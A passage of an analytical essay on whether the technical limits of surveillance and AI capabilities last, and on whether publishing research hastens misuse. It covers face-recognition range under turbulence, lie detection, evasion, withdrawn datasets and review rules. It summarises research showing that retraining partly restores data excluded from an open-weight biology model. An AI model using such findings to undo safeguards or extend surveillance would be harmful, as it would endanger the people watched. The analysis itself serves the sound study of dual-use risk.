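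Turbulent air blurs the picture further. Physicists measure the strength of the turbulence with the refractive index structure constant, Cₙ². Liu and colleagues give a range from 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻¹⁴ for the conditions in BRIAR. From this constant one can calculate the Fried parameter r₀, which is roughly the lens diameter beyond which a bigger lens stops giving a sharper picture. For light from a face, through equally turbulent air all the way,

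r₀ = (0.16 k² Cₙ² L)^(−3/5), with k = 2π/λ.

At 1 km, with Cₙ² at 10⁻¹⁴, r₀ is about 4 cm. (The factor for starlight, 0.42 instead of 0.16, would give 2.3 cm.) The 30 cm lens then resolves no more detail than a 4 cm lens would in still air, about four points between the eyes. At the calm end of the range, r₀ is about 2.6 metres, and the air barely affects resolution.

The table gives the number of points between the eyes at three distances.

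| Distance | 10 cm lens, still air | 30 cm lens, still air | 30 cm lens, strong turbulence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 31 | 94 | 26 |
| 650 m | 14 | 43 | 8 |
| 1,000 m | 9 | 28 | 4 |

In turbulent air, doubling the distance roughly triples the blur, because r₀ shrinks as the path gets longer. That fits the drop in accuracy that Hom and colleagues found between 300 and 650 metres. The comparison is rough because they describe turbulence only as low or high.

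A face with four points between the eyes has about nine across its width, which a camera can record in 18 pixels. Komaty and colleagues' programs did little better than guessing on single pictures of faces that size.

There is a partial way around the turbulence. The formula describes the average blur, but the air changes constantly and occasionally lets a sharp picture through. Fried (1978), in *Probability of Getting a Lucky Short-Exposure Image Through Turbulence*, estimated the chance of this as

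5.6 · exp(−0.156 (D/r₀)²)

for lenses several times wider than r₀. For the 30 cm lens at 1 km that is about one picture in a thousand, or one every half minute at 30 frames a second. Unfortunately for the operator, a sharp patch in such air is only about a centimetre wide, so software has to assemble the face from many patches. FarSight's repair network also combines several frames, and it helped only a little.

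Moving the camera closer is easier. At 300 metres, the same lens in the same bad air resolves 26 points instead of four. The operator can also wait for calmer air, because turbulence near the ground is usually strongest on sunny afternoons and weaker around sunrise and sunset. Optics limits what one lens can resolve from one place through one body of air, so a misuser who can change any of these may not face the limit for long. The limit therefore protects people much less from a government with drones than from someone who has to stay a kilometre away on a hot day.

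### Information that is not in the recording

Other limits come from the recording itself. If X is a person's identity, Y a recording of them and Z the output of any program that sees only Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is the number of bits that one thing reveals about the other. Picking out one person among 1,000 takes about ten bits. A recording that reveals only that somebody belongs to the tallest eighth of the group supplies three, which leaves 125 candidates. No program can reduce that number using the recording alone, however good it is.

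When every program fails on a recording, it is hard to tell whether the information is missing or nobody has learned to use it. NIST's concourse video of 2015, for example, contained the information even though every program failed on it. One program's success is enough to show that the information is there.

Grother and colleagues thought in 2017 that recognition "essentially only succeeds" with a clear line of sight to a sufficiently frontal face, at least when the enrolled picture is frontal. By 2024, NIST's test included people who never face the camera directly. The best program still missed 20% on the celebrity footage. Hom and colleagues attribute the difficulty of that footage to heads turned far to the side and to enrolment pictures that were also unposed. It is unknown how much of that 20% a later program could recover.

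### Emotions and lies

Many people feared the ability of software to read emotions from faces, but it has not expanded much, even though companies have sold such software for over a decade. The software can recognise a scowl fairly well, but a scowl is weak evidence of anger. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and concluded that people express the same emotion in different ways, and that a scowl often communicates something other than an emotion.

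Suppose people scowl 30% of the time when they are angry and 5% of the time when they are not, and that one person in 20 is angry. Then only 24% of scowling people are angry. A system that detected every scowl correctly and labeled it as anger would be wrong about three times out of four, and a sharper camera would not reduce that error.

Lies are probably even harder to detect. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined many experiments and found that people correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. That doesn't prove that lies leave no detectable signs, since programs can notice things that people can't. But training a program requires recordings of people who had something to lose, and researchers must know for certain which of them lied. In the laboratory, volunteers usually lie because a researcher told them to. At a border,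 people have real reasons to lie, but often nobody finds out whether they did. More money would pay for more recordings, but researchers would still find it hard to learn who lied in them.

No published test seems to show that a program can reliably detect lies from faces at a real border or in a real police interview. The European Union nevertheless funded iBorderCtrl, a project to build an automated lie detector for travellers. Since February 2025, EU law has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical and safety purposes. It classes lie detectors for police and border guards as high-risk but does not ban them. The limit on accuracy has lasted, but it does not prevent people from using a program that makes many mistakes, as with Rite Aid's face recognition.

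The limit could also end without any progress on faces. A program with access to a person's messages, including one saying they have just lost their job, may guess their mood quite well. A team could then have correctly predicted that faces would reveal little about emotion and still be wrong about emotion recognition, just as a correct forecast about faces seen from drones did not cover gait.

### People who hide on purpose

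The difficulty of recognizing people who try to evade face recognition may be another lasting limit. Grother and colleagues write that hiding or altering the face "can be 100% effective". Neither round of NIST's video test included people trying to evade recognition, so the tests can't confirm this or show whether evasion has become harder since 2015.

During the pandemic, masks lost part of the protection they gave against face recognition within months of becoming common enough to be worth some engineering. In July 2020 NIST reported a test of how well programs verified people's identities from photographs with masks digitally drawn on. The best programs failed about 5% of the time, up from about 0.3% without masks. By that November, some developers had cut their errors on masked faces by up to a factor of ten compared with their pre-pandemic programs. This evidence is indirect, because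 the people photographed were not trying to hide and checking one claimed identity is easier than searching a gallery.

Hiding the whole face keeps it out of the recording, so that limit should last longer, but it depends on the person keeping their face hidden. Grother and colleagues point out that effective evasion requires knowing where the cameras are and when face recognition may be in use, and that without this knowledge a person would have to keep up the effort continuously. Someone who passes 20 cameras a day, with an independent 99% chance of hiding from each, would get through a day unrecognised 82% of the time, but through a month only about 0.2% of the time. This is a bigger problem for a dissident, who may need to hide for years, than for a bank robber, who needs to hide for ten minutes. The dissident could also be recognised by their walk, or ordered by police to take the mask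 off.

### Training data left out on purpose

Developers sometimes create a limit by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Unlike the other limits discussed here, this one is a safeguard, but it can fail in a similar way.

Evo 2 is a model trained on the DNA of many organisms. To reduce the risk of misuse, its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model did badly on those viruses, which seemed to show that it had learned little about them.

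In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that later training restored some of what the developers had excluded from the model's original training. The model quickly regained its ability on close relatives of the material used in the later training, but generalised much less well to more distant relatives, and in one case hardly at all. On another task, later training closed much of the gap to a model trained without the exclusion, although the predictions remained weak. The released model already contained some relevant information before any further training.

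These tests undermine the range premise for models that people can download and retrain. Poor performance at release shows what a model does by default, and it may be able to do much more after a little more training. The tests were run on a computer, so they don't show that the model would help anybody make a virus.

Leaving out training data has a better record in language models. Wei and colleagues note that it has sometimes been a robust safeguard there, even after some training meant to undo it. How well this works probably depends largely on whether outsiders can retrain the model and get the missing data. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and controls any further training, outsiders can't easily restore what the developer left out.

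### Limits that fell are easier to remember

People tend to write more about technical limits that were overcome than about those that remain, such as the failure to build a lie detector that works. Anyone who judges from well-known cases will therefore probably underestimate how long limits last.

Suppose that researchers stated 100 limits 20 years ago and that 30 have fallen. If people still talk about 90% of those that fell and 20% of those that held, they remember 27 failures and 14 survivals. It looks as though two-thirds of limits fall, when the true share is 30%. In general,

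true odds of falling = remembered odds × (share of survivals remembered) / (share of falls remembered).

Nobody knows these shares for AI research, so the formula can't supply a corrected figure. It does indicate which way to adjust.

A better approach is to fix the list of limits in advance and follow all of them. NIST did something close to this when it searched its old video again. On all six sets of footage it compared, the best miss rate fell by at least two-thirds between 2015 and 2024. Nobody chose those sets because the limits had fallen there, so the evidence within face recognition is fairly free of selection bias. But agencies kept paying for face recognition tests partly because the technology kept improving, so it is a poor sample of AI capabilities in general.

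The three obstacles to the language decoder could also have been listed in 2023, and one of them was overcome within about a year. Emotion recognition, lie detection and perhaps evasion are cases where the limits have held.

Other biases make limits look more durable than they are. An intelligence agency that gets around a limit is unlikely to publish the result. Many limits in brain decoding are also only a few years old, so researchers have had little time to overcome them.

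### How long a limit with several routes can hold

A limit may be fairly safe from each way around it and still unlikely to last. Suppose there are several such routes, and that people find a way through them at yearly rates r₁, r₂ and so on. The chance that the limit holds for T years is then

exp(−(r₁ + r₂ + …)T).

With one route at 8% a year, the limit has a 45% chance of holding for ten years. With three routes at that rate, the chance is exp(−2.4), or about 9%. For the portrait recogniser in 2001, the three routes might have been better correction for turned heads, a new kind of program, and much more training data. In fact, the last two worked together, which breaks one of the model's assumptions.

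The model assumes that the routes are independent. If a single advance, such as a better general-purpose vision model, would open all three, they are closer to one route, and the chance that the limit holds is nearer to 45%.

The 9% estimate also assumes that any one advance is enough. A security service with a resisting prisoner may need three separate advances. If each arrives at a rate of 8% a year, each has about a 55% chance of arriving within ten years, and the chance that all three do is 0.55³, or about 17%. The limit therefore has an 83% chance of lasting ten years if the misuser needs all three advances, compared with 9% if any one is enough.

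The model assumes the rates are known, but they never are. Suppose the total rate is equally likely to be 4% or 44% a year. The average is still 24%, as with three routes at 8%, but the chance that the limit lasts ten years rises to 34%. A limit that does last ten years almost certainly has the 4% rate. A limit that many capable people have tried to overcome for decades therefore deserves more trust than a new one.

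Even so, a long record proves less than people tend to think. If a limit has held for n years, a constant failure rate of up to about 3/n a year is still compatible with that record at the usual 95% level, because exp(−3) is about 5%. Twenty years without a reliable lie detector would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 15% a year. The calculation also includes only the ways around the limit that somebody thought of. An observer in 2001 would probably have left out social networks full of labelled photographs.

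### Whether AI shortens the skilled work

The model's last assumption is that the rates stay constant. These rates may now be rising for limits that depend on skilled labour, because AI systems do a growing share of that labour.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results on public models. The horizon keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

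That describes what models can do alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had AI help, so the figure measures the gain from a newer model and leaves out the gain from having any AI at all. The task resembles the kind of work that made FarSight's detection five times faster.

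Models do worse on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models are improving at this too, with Opus 5.5 reaching "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

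This difference matters for the persistence premise. Most of the work of widening a face recogniser's range can be checked automatically. An AI agent can change the program, run it on labelled video, measure the miss rate and try again. It can't test a lie detector this way, because nobody has enough recordings in which the truth is known. So AI help should shorten the life of the portrait team's limit much more than that of the limit on lie detection.

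The size of the effect remains uncertain, and the time horizons are rough. Faisal notes that most of the human completion times in the new set of tasks are estimates. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

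A more serious objection is that real work is messier than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's measure. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

OpenAI's own figures still show fast improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves finished models.

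In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

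A factor of two at Anthropic would not mean a factor of two for a biometrics project, because part of such a project consists of filming people. If a share p of the work is skilled computer work and AI makes that part s times faster, the project takes

(1 − p) + p/s

of its original time. If half of BRIAR's planned 48 months had been computer work and AI had made it 1.8 times faster, the programme would have taken about 37 months. Even infinitely fast programmers would only have brought it down to 24. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes a similar point about AI research, which has many potential bottlenecks, so that overall progress will probably lag behind the company's measures of faster coding and more experiments.

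In the survival model, this means raising only the rates that depend on skilled work. Suppose the three routes each have a rate of 8% a year, and that two need mainly programming while the third needs a new sensor. If AI doubles the rates of the two programming routes, the chance that the limit lasts ten years falls from 9% to about 2%. The chance that it lasts three years falls by more percentage points, from 49% to 30%. If the limit instead depends on a single new sensor, its chance of lasting three years stays at 79% unless AI also speeds up sensor design.

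## Whether the publication helps others extend the range

If AI systems take over much of the programming, the portrait team's limit may last only a few years. The team could then rely on the contribution premise and argue that, even without its paper, somebody would have built a recogniser for crowds at about the same time.

### Who gains from a paper

In the framework of Shevlane and Dafoe, this depends on whether misusers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it.

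Misusers can get the same knowledge without the paper by discovering it themselves, learning it from other misusers, or reading another team's paper. To use the paper, they have to find it, understand it, and supply whatever it leaves out, such as data, computers or trained staff. Some papers on defence also help attackers, because someone who knows how a detector works can design around it.

The number of people in the "Goldilocks zone", who can use a result but couldn't have discovered it, depends on the result. Shevlane and Dafoe describe two extreme cases. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, publishing it helps even very capable groups. If a result takes almost no skill to apply, like ready-made code for breaking into a computer, publishing it helps even amateurs.

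A large intelligence agency probably gains little from the portrait team's paper, because it can hire people to build a recogniser. A stalker gains little too, because he can't retrain one. The paper helps people in between, such as a small company that sells cameras to police forces and has a few good engineers but no research laboratory. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against "cherry-picking the most capable actors", so the team can't establish the contribution premise by pointing out that the Chinese government already has face recognition.

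The people who extend a capability's range are often not the people who misuse it. University researchers might read the portrait paper, make the method work on turned heads and release the code, which the stalker then downloads. The contribution premise fails if the paper helped those researchers, even if nobody who misuses the method has read it.

### What happened to GPT-2's steering problem

Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to assess a paper by the "subsequent family of models and methods" rather than by the weaknesses of a single model. One of their examples is research on image generation, which later helped people put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. The other is the objection about steering GPT-2.

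That limit was already doubtful when the model came out. In February 2019 OpenAI wrote that language models were "becoming increasingly easy to steer". It suggested training GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, so that a user could choose the star rating and the type of product. CTRL and Grover made steering easier later that year. But in November, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages without a lot of human oversight. They expected this difficulty to encourage somebody to build an easy public interface, which unskilled people could misuse, but couldn't predict when.

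GPT-3, released in 2020, could continue a pattern after seeing a few examples. OpenAI then trained its models on people's ratings of their answers, which made them much better at following written instructions, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anyone could now ask for a news story of a given length with a given slant. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its models, although it did not think using them had gained the operations much of an audience.

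The persistence premise failed for GPT-2, but the contribution premise is harder to judge. Other people did build on the publication. Grover, for example, used GPT-2's architecture. But OpenAI did much of the work that removed the limit, and it would have had GPT-2 whether or not it published. The language decoder has a similar history, since two members of the original team cut the amount of data it needed. When the team that would publish a paper is also the most likely to extend the range, withholding the paper does little unless the team also changes what it does next.

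### Papers and the patents that cite them

In a study whose final version appeared in *Nature* in 2025, Kalluri and colleagues tried to measure how much computer vision research feeds into surveillance. They collected papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, along with the patents that cite them. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, the study covered more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents, and the number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. The researchers also read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents by hand and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people.

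The preprint *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) gives more detail on the fivefold rise. The number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose from 335 in the 1990s to more than 1,800 in the 2010s, and their share of the papers that any patent cited rose from about half to 79%. These figures imply that patents cited roughly 670 papers from the 1990s and 2,300 from the 2010s. Most of the rise therefore came from patents citing about 3.4 times as many papers for any purpose. The shift towards surveillance contributed a factor of about 1.6.

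The definition of surveillance is also broad. A program counted a patent as surveillance if it contained any of 57 words or phrases, which included "surveillance" and "prison" but also "hand", "office" and "recommend". The team checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable ones, but a patent for a robot that passes a cup into someone's hand could still count. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a narrower definition, limited to algorithms such as face recognition that could help someone watch individuals or groups.

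A patent citation does not prove that anybody needed the paper, and this is a larger problem for the contribution premise. A manual check of the data behind the study found that over 99% of the citation links were correct. But applicants in the United States must disclose relevant earlier work that they know about, whether or not they used it, and patent examiners add citations as well. A company may also cite a paper to explain how its invention differs.

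Even if the company's engineers did use the paper, they might have managed with another one. Suppose a patent cites five papers, each describing a good enough way to find faces in a picture. The study counts all five as contributing, although the invention would still have gone ahead if any one of them had been missing. If all five had been missing, it might have taken years longer.

Patent counts can also miss contributions. An intelligence agency is unlikely to patent its methods, and a patent may cite a later paper but not the earlier one that led to it. The study shows that surveillance draws heavily on computer vision research, but it can't show how much a particular paper sped up any surveillance product.

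### Datasets that stayed in use after withdrawal

Face recognition datasets offer somewhat better evidence than patent citations, which can include papers that nobody used. A team that trains a recogniser on a dataset has used it.

MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft released in 2016, contained about ten million photographs of 100,000 people, taken from the web without their consent. DukeMTMC contained video of people walking around the campus of Duke University. Their creators withdrew both datasets in April 2019, after criticism of how they had collected the data and how others were using it.

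Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, sampled about a fifth of the papers that cited these datasets. Among papers from 2020, the year after the withdrawal, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives and 73 of DukeMTMC or its derivatives. If the rest of the papers were similar, the totals for that year would be about 270 and 365. Copies of MS-Celeb-1M were still on file-sharing sites, and 20 online repositories still offered recognisers trained on it. Microsoft's licence had allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 of the 21 repositories that Peng and colleagues found offered their models under commercial licences.

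In late 2026, more than seven years after Microsoft withdrew the data, other researchers were still making it more useful. In *Different Defects, Different Effects*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) trained recognisers on MS1MV3, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M with 5.2 million pictures. Removing near-duplicates let them reach the same accuracy in about 24% fewer training steps.

*Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 training datasets of real faces that were once public. The original creators no longer distribute ten of these, but other people often do. One of the three that remain available, MS1MV2, is itself a version of MS-Celeb-1M. Two leading conferences now caution researchers against using withdrawn data.

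People also adapted the datasets to new conditions. Peng and colleagues examined 41 derivatives of MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC and the older Labeled Faces in the Wild, and judged that 21 of them made a new application possible. In one, researchers had added masks to the faces in Labeled Faces in the Wild so that others could work on recognising masked people. The original creators had released Labeled Faces in the Wild in 2007, when face recognition was too weak for commercial use. The best program's accuracy at judging whether two pictures showed the same person rose from about 84.5% in 2010 to 99.9% in 2021. Commercial systems produced three of the 38 results on the dataset's website from before 2014, and 41 of the 49 added after 2016.

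All this shows that people used the data, but not that they needed it. The largest companies clearly didn't need MS-Celeb-1M. By 2015, Facebook had a private collection of 500 million pictures of ten million people, according to Borsukiewicz and colleagues' list. The public datasets mattered more to universities and smaller firms, and *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) credits these datasets with spurring rapid progress in the mid-2010s.

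Other teams also released substitutes fairly quickly. MegaFace2 followed in 2017 with about half as many pictures but six times as many people. It had only about seven pictures of each person, which gives a network fewer examples of the same face from different angles. VGGFace2 came out in 2018 with far fewer people but more than 360 pictures of each. In 2021 another team released WebFace42M. Estimates in *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) imply that about 89% of the people in MS1MV3 also appear in WebFace42M.

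Even Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, one of the most influential face datasets, may have given smaller teams a head start of only a year or two. That estimate may be too low, because the usefulness of MS-Celeb-1M may have helped prompt later teams to build their own datasets.

### Someone else would publish soon

In 2019 Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, asked OpenAI to release GPT-2 in full. In his essay *OpenAI*, published in The Gradient, he argues that other people will replicate any discovery within years, if not months, unless some external force stops research.

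OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 in February 2019. In August, OpenAI reported that several organisations had built systems that could train a model of that size, but that nobody had released one. Later that month, two recent master's students from Brown University released one, partly to show how easy it was. By the time OpenAI released its own in November, some researchers thought the replications had made the withholding pointless, according to MIT Technology Review.

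This suggests that withholding the model gained about six months. But the people who replicated GPT-2 had OpenAI's paper and smaller models to work from, so the six months measure only what the full trained model added to those, not how long other groups would have taken to produce something similar if OpenAI had published nothing. Solaiman and colleagues similarly argued that once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released a small version, it could no longer rely on secrecy to stop a motivated group.

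Someone who replicates a model may also decide not to publish it. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced that he had replicated OpenAI's GPT-2 and would release it in defiance of the company. According to CSET, he kept it private after discussions with OpenAI and other researchers.

Shevlane and Dafoe think that researchers should leave this defence out of their decisions altogether. They should ask instead what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". A simple model shows why this matters. If n other teams could produce the same result, and each publishes at a rate of r per year, the expected wait for the first of them is

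1 / (n · r).

If ten other teams each have a 20% chance a year of reaching the result, the expected wait is half a year. Each team can correctly say that its own paper brings the result forward by only about six months. But if a team and eight of the other ten all held back, the expected wait would be two and a half years.

This reply is weaker because the portrait team can't choose for the other ten teams. If the others are going to publish anyway, the portrait team gives up all the benefits of its paper for a six-month delay, though that delay may still be worthwhile. The reply is much stronger where teams can decide together, such as through a conference rule, or where one team's restraint is likely to influence others, as OpenAI's seems to have influenced Leahy.

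### One paper adds little

*How Private is Private?* (2026), which tests methods for hiding people's identities in pictures, makes this defence carefully. It acknowledges that its tests could help people evade lawful face recognition, but calls the risk "modest" because the recognisers and evasion methods it uses are already public, which a reader can check. Academics offered a vaguer version in 2019, when many dismissed GPT-2 as "nothing special", according to Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019).

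Small contributions add up. Suppose that 1,000 papers together bring crowd recognition forward by five years. Each paper accounts for less than two days on average, so every author can truthfully say that one paper made almost no difference. But if the technology harms 100 people a year, it harms 500 people in those five extra years, or one for every two papers.

That average is probably misleading, because contributions are so unequal. Most of the thousand papers may have hastened nothing, while one dataset or trained network may have hastened the result by months. In that case the defence is correct for most papers, but the portrait team would still have to explain why its own paper is one of them. That is hard to do if the paper also describes the method as a major advance.

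People who use this defence also tend to praise publication for speeding up research. Zhang wrote that open code lets researchers build on existing work "in the blink of an eye". He may well be right, but if so, open code probably also speeds up the research that extends a capability to conditions where people can misuse it.

### Openness warns the public and helps defenders

Zhang argued mainly that technologies of deception lose most of their power once people know about them. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that anyone could alter a photograph, whereas people who have grown up with Photoshop are harder to fool. For a related reason, Grover's makers published their program, which writes fake news. They wanted to help others build detectors for it.

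Shevlane and Dafoe reply that this depends on whether defenders can act on the warning. For software flaws they usually can, because a company can often write a fix within weeks and many programs install it automatically. Other flaws are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which may be harder still to replace. For example, criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice to get money from a company relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice.

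Detectors have limits too. Grover's makers found that when they ran its articles through a detector, the ones that got past were harder to detect afterwards, unless they trained the detector on many such articles. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way.

For face recognition, a warning helps the individual even less, because people can't easily change their faces after learning that a camera can recognise them. The warning may even cause some of the harm, because the mere possibility of surveillance can make people afraid and lead them to censor themselves, as Kalluri and colleagues note.

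But this reply covers only what individuals and engineers can do. A city council can ban the cameras, and is more likely to do so if it knows that they work. Anyone who still thinks, as the ACLU did in 2002, that the debate can wait until the systems work can look up NIST's later results. Without such published results, intelligence agencies might learn years before the public that a limit no longer applies.

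But a warning of this kind doesn't require much detail. NIST publishes error rates without explaining how the programs work. So the argument supports publishing how well a system performs, and under what conditions, much more than it supports releasing the code, the training data or the trained model. There may be other good reasons to release those, such as scientific progress and economic growth, which Shevlane and Dafoe's framework deliberately leaves out.

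### An estimate of the added harm

If somebody would extend the range sooner or later anyway, publication is responsible only for the harm in the years by which it brings the extension forward. The added harm is then roughly

p · T · h,

where p is the chance that somebody extends the range, T is the number of years by which the publication hastens this, and h is the harm per year once the capability works.

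Suppose there is a 60% chance that somebody makes the portrait recogniser work on crowds, that the paper brings this forward by half a year, and that the police then use it to harm 100 people a year. The expected added harm is 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30 people. If the paper does not bring the extension forward, the added harm is zero, even if the extension is certain and the harm is enormous.

The table keeps p at 0.6 and h at 100 people a year.

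| Effect of the paper | T in years | People harmed because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hastens nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Hastens the extension by a week | 0.02 | 1 |
| Hastens it by six months | 0.5 | 30 |
| Probably hastens nothing, but has a 10% chance of hastening it by five years | 0.5 | 30 |
| Hastens it by two and a half years, because most other teams hold back | 2.5 | 150 |

Authors are most likely to overlook the fourth row. T should be an average over everything the paper might do, not the most likely outcome. A team may be right that its paper will probably make no difference, but if there is a one in ten chance that the paper will have as much effect as MS-Celeb-1M, the team's estimate should still be 30 people.

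Publication may also help defenders. If it brings forward a ban or countermeasure by half a year, and that measure would spare 20 people a year, the same calculation gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 20, or six people spared, and the net harm falls from 30 people to 24. The team should include this benefit only if it can name the defence and say who would adopt it.

The formula gives too low an answer if nobody would have extended the range in time without the paper. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the chance of a timely extension is 60% with publication and 30% without it, and that the misuse would last ten years. The extra 30 percentage points then add 0.3 × 10 × 100, or 300 people, on top of any harm from hastening an extension that would have happened anyway. The formula is most likely to give too low an answer for a team working on something that hardly anyone else is trying to do. Such a team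 also has the least reason to expect that someone else would publish soon.

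## What existing review rules ask about future capability

The portrait team will probably never have to show anyone an estimate like this, but it may have to answer questions from a conference and a university board that protects research participants. A biologist in a similar position would also have to satisfy a funder, and European law may apply to whoever sells the finished product. How far each of these rules covers later work depends mostly on a few words in its text.

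### What conferences ask

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring each paper to include a statement of its broader impact. A year later its programme chairs replaced the statement with a checklist. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explains that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom over how to discuss it.

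NeurIPS (2026) asks in its current checklist whether a paper discusses its possible positive and negative impacts. It expects many papers to be foundational and not tied to any application, but says authors should point out "a direct path to any negative applications". For example, it says a paper that improves the quality of image generators could reasonably mention deepfakes, but a paper on a general method for training neural networks needn't mention that the method could help people build deepfake generators faster.

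The word "direct" is undefined, and whether the portrait team should mention crowds depends on its meaning. Getting from portraits to crowds requires research by other people, so on a strict reading the path is indirect and the team can leave it out. The deepfake example suggests a looser reading, because someone else still has to turn a better image generator into a disinformation tool. On that reading, the team should mention crowds.

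The exemption for general methods is easy to defend, because without it nearly every paper on training would need the same paragraph about deepfakes, which readers would ignore. But much of the increase in the range of face and gait recognition came from general methods. Neither convolutional networks nor DINOv2, the vision model inside FarSight's gait network, was made for surveillance. Papers introducing such methods would probably qualify for the exemption.

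ICML (2024) also referred to a "direct path to negative applications". ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main conferences on language software, leaves out "direct" and encourages authors to discuss risks if they see "a path". Range extension fits that wording more easily, since a path can have several steps.

The NeurIPS checklist also has a question about limitations, and one of its examples is a face recogniser that may perform poorly on low-resolution or badly lit pictures. The portrait team therefore has to report its operating range in one answer and its possible misuses in another. No item covers whether the limitation will last. A team could copy its limitations into the answer about misuse and so make the argument from narrow range without considering the persistence premise.

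The conference does ask that authors' claims reflect "how much the results can be expected to generalize to other settings". A team that expects its method to work on turned heads after some retraining might well say so, because doing so would make the paper more attractive.

The NeurIPS checklist does better on the premise that a system's current limits prevent harm. It tells authors to consider harm from a system that works correctly, from one that gives wrong results in its intended use, and from misuse. An author who followed this advice would have to consider cases like Rite Aid's, where wrong facial recognition matches harmed customers.

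The conference also has a code of ethics, which NeurIPS (2026) includes in its handbook for authors and reviewers. Under the code, authors should consider "foreseeable situations" in which people could use their technology to harm others, including through misuse. This standard is broader than one that requires a direct path to harm. In 2001 it was foreseeable that face recognition would improve, even though nobody could say how. But authors only have to consider such situations. The conference refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, but "strongly" discourages work that could be used to deny people privacy.

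Enforcement is light by design. Papers without the checklist are rejected unread, but authors may answer "no" to a question if they justify it. NeurIPS (2026) reminds reviewers in its evaluations and datasets track that such answers are "typically not grounds for rejection". When the checklist began, ethics reviewers could comment on a paper but not reject it, though the programme chairs could in extreme cases. Beygelzimer and colleagues wanted reviewers to reward authors for admitting limitations and possible harms. Authors would soon stop admitting them if doing so led to rejection. The disadvantage is that a team can call a risk very low, as Prajwal and colleagues did with lip reading through street cameras, and the checklist does not require evidence that the risk will stay low.

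### How authors answer

Few machine learning papers discussed possible negative effects before conferences asked authors to address them. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from before 2020 and found that 1% discussed such effects. Requiring a statement got more authors to write something. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos studied a sample of the 2020 statements and found that they varied a lot in how specific they were and how certain their authors sounded.

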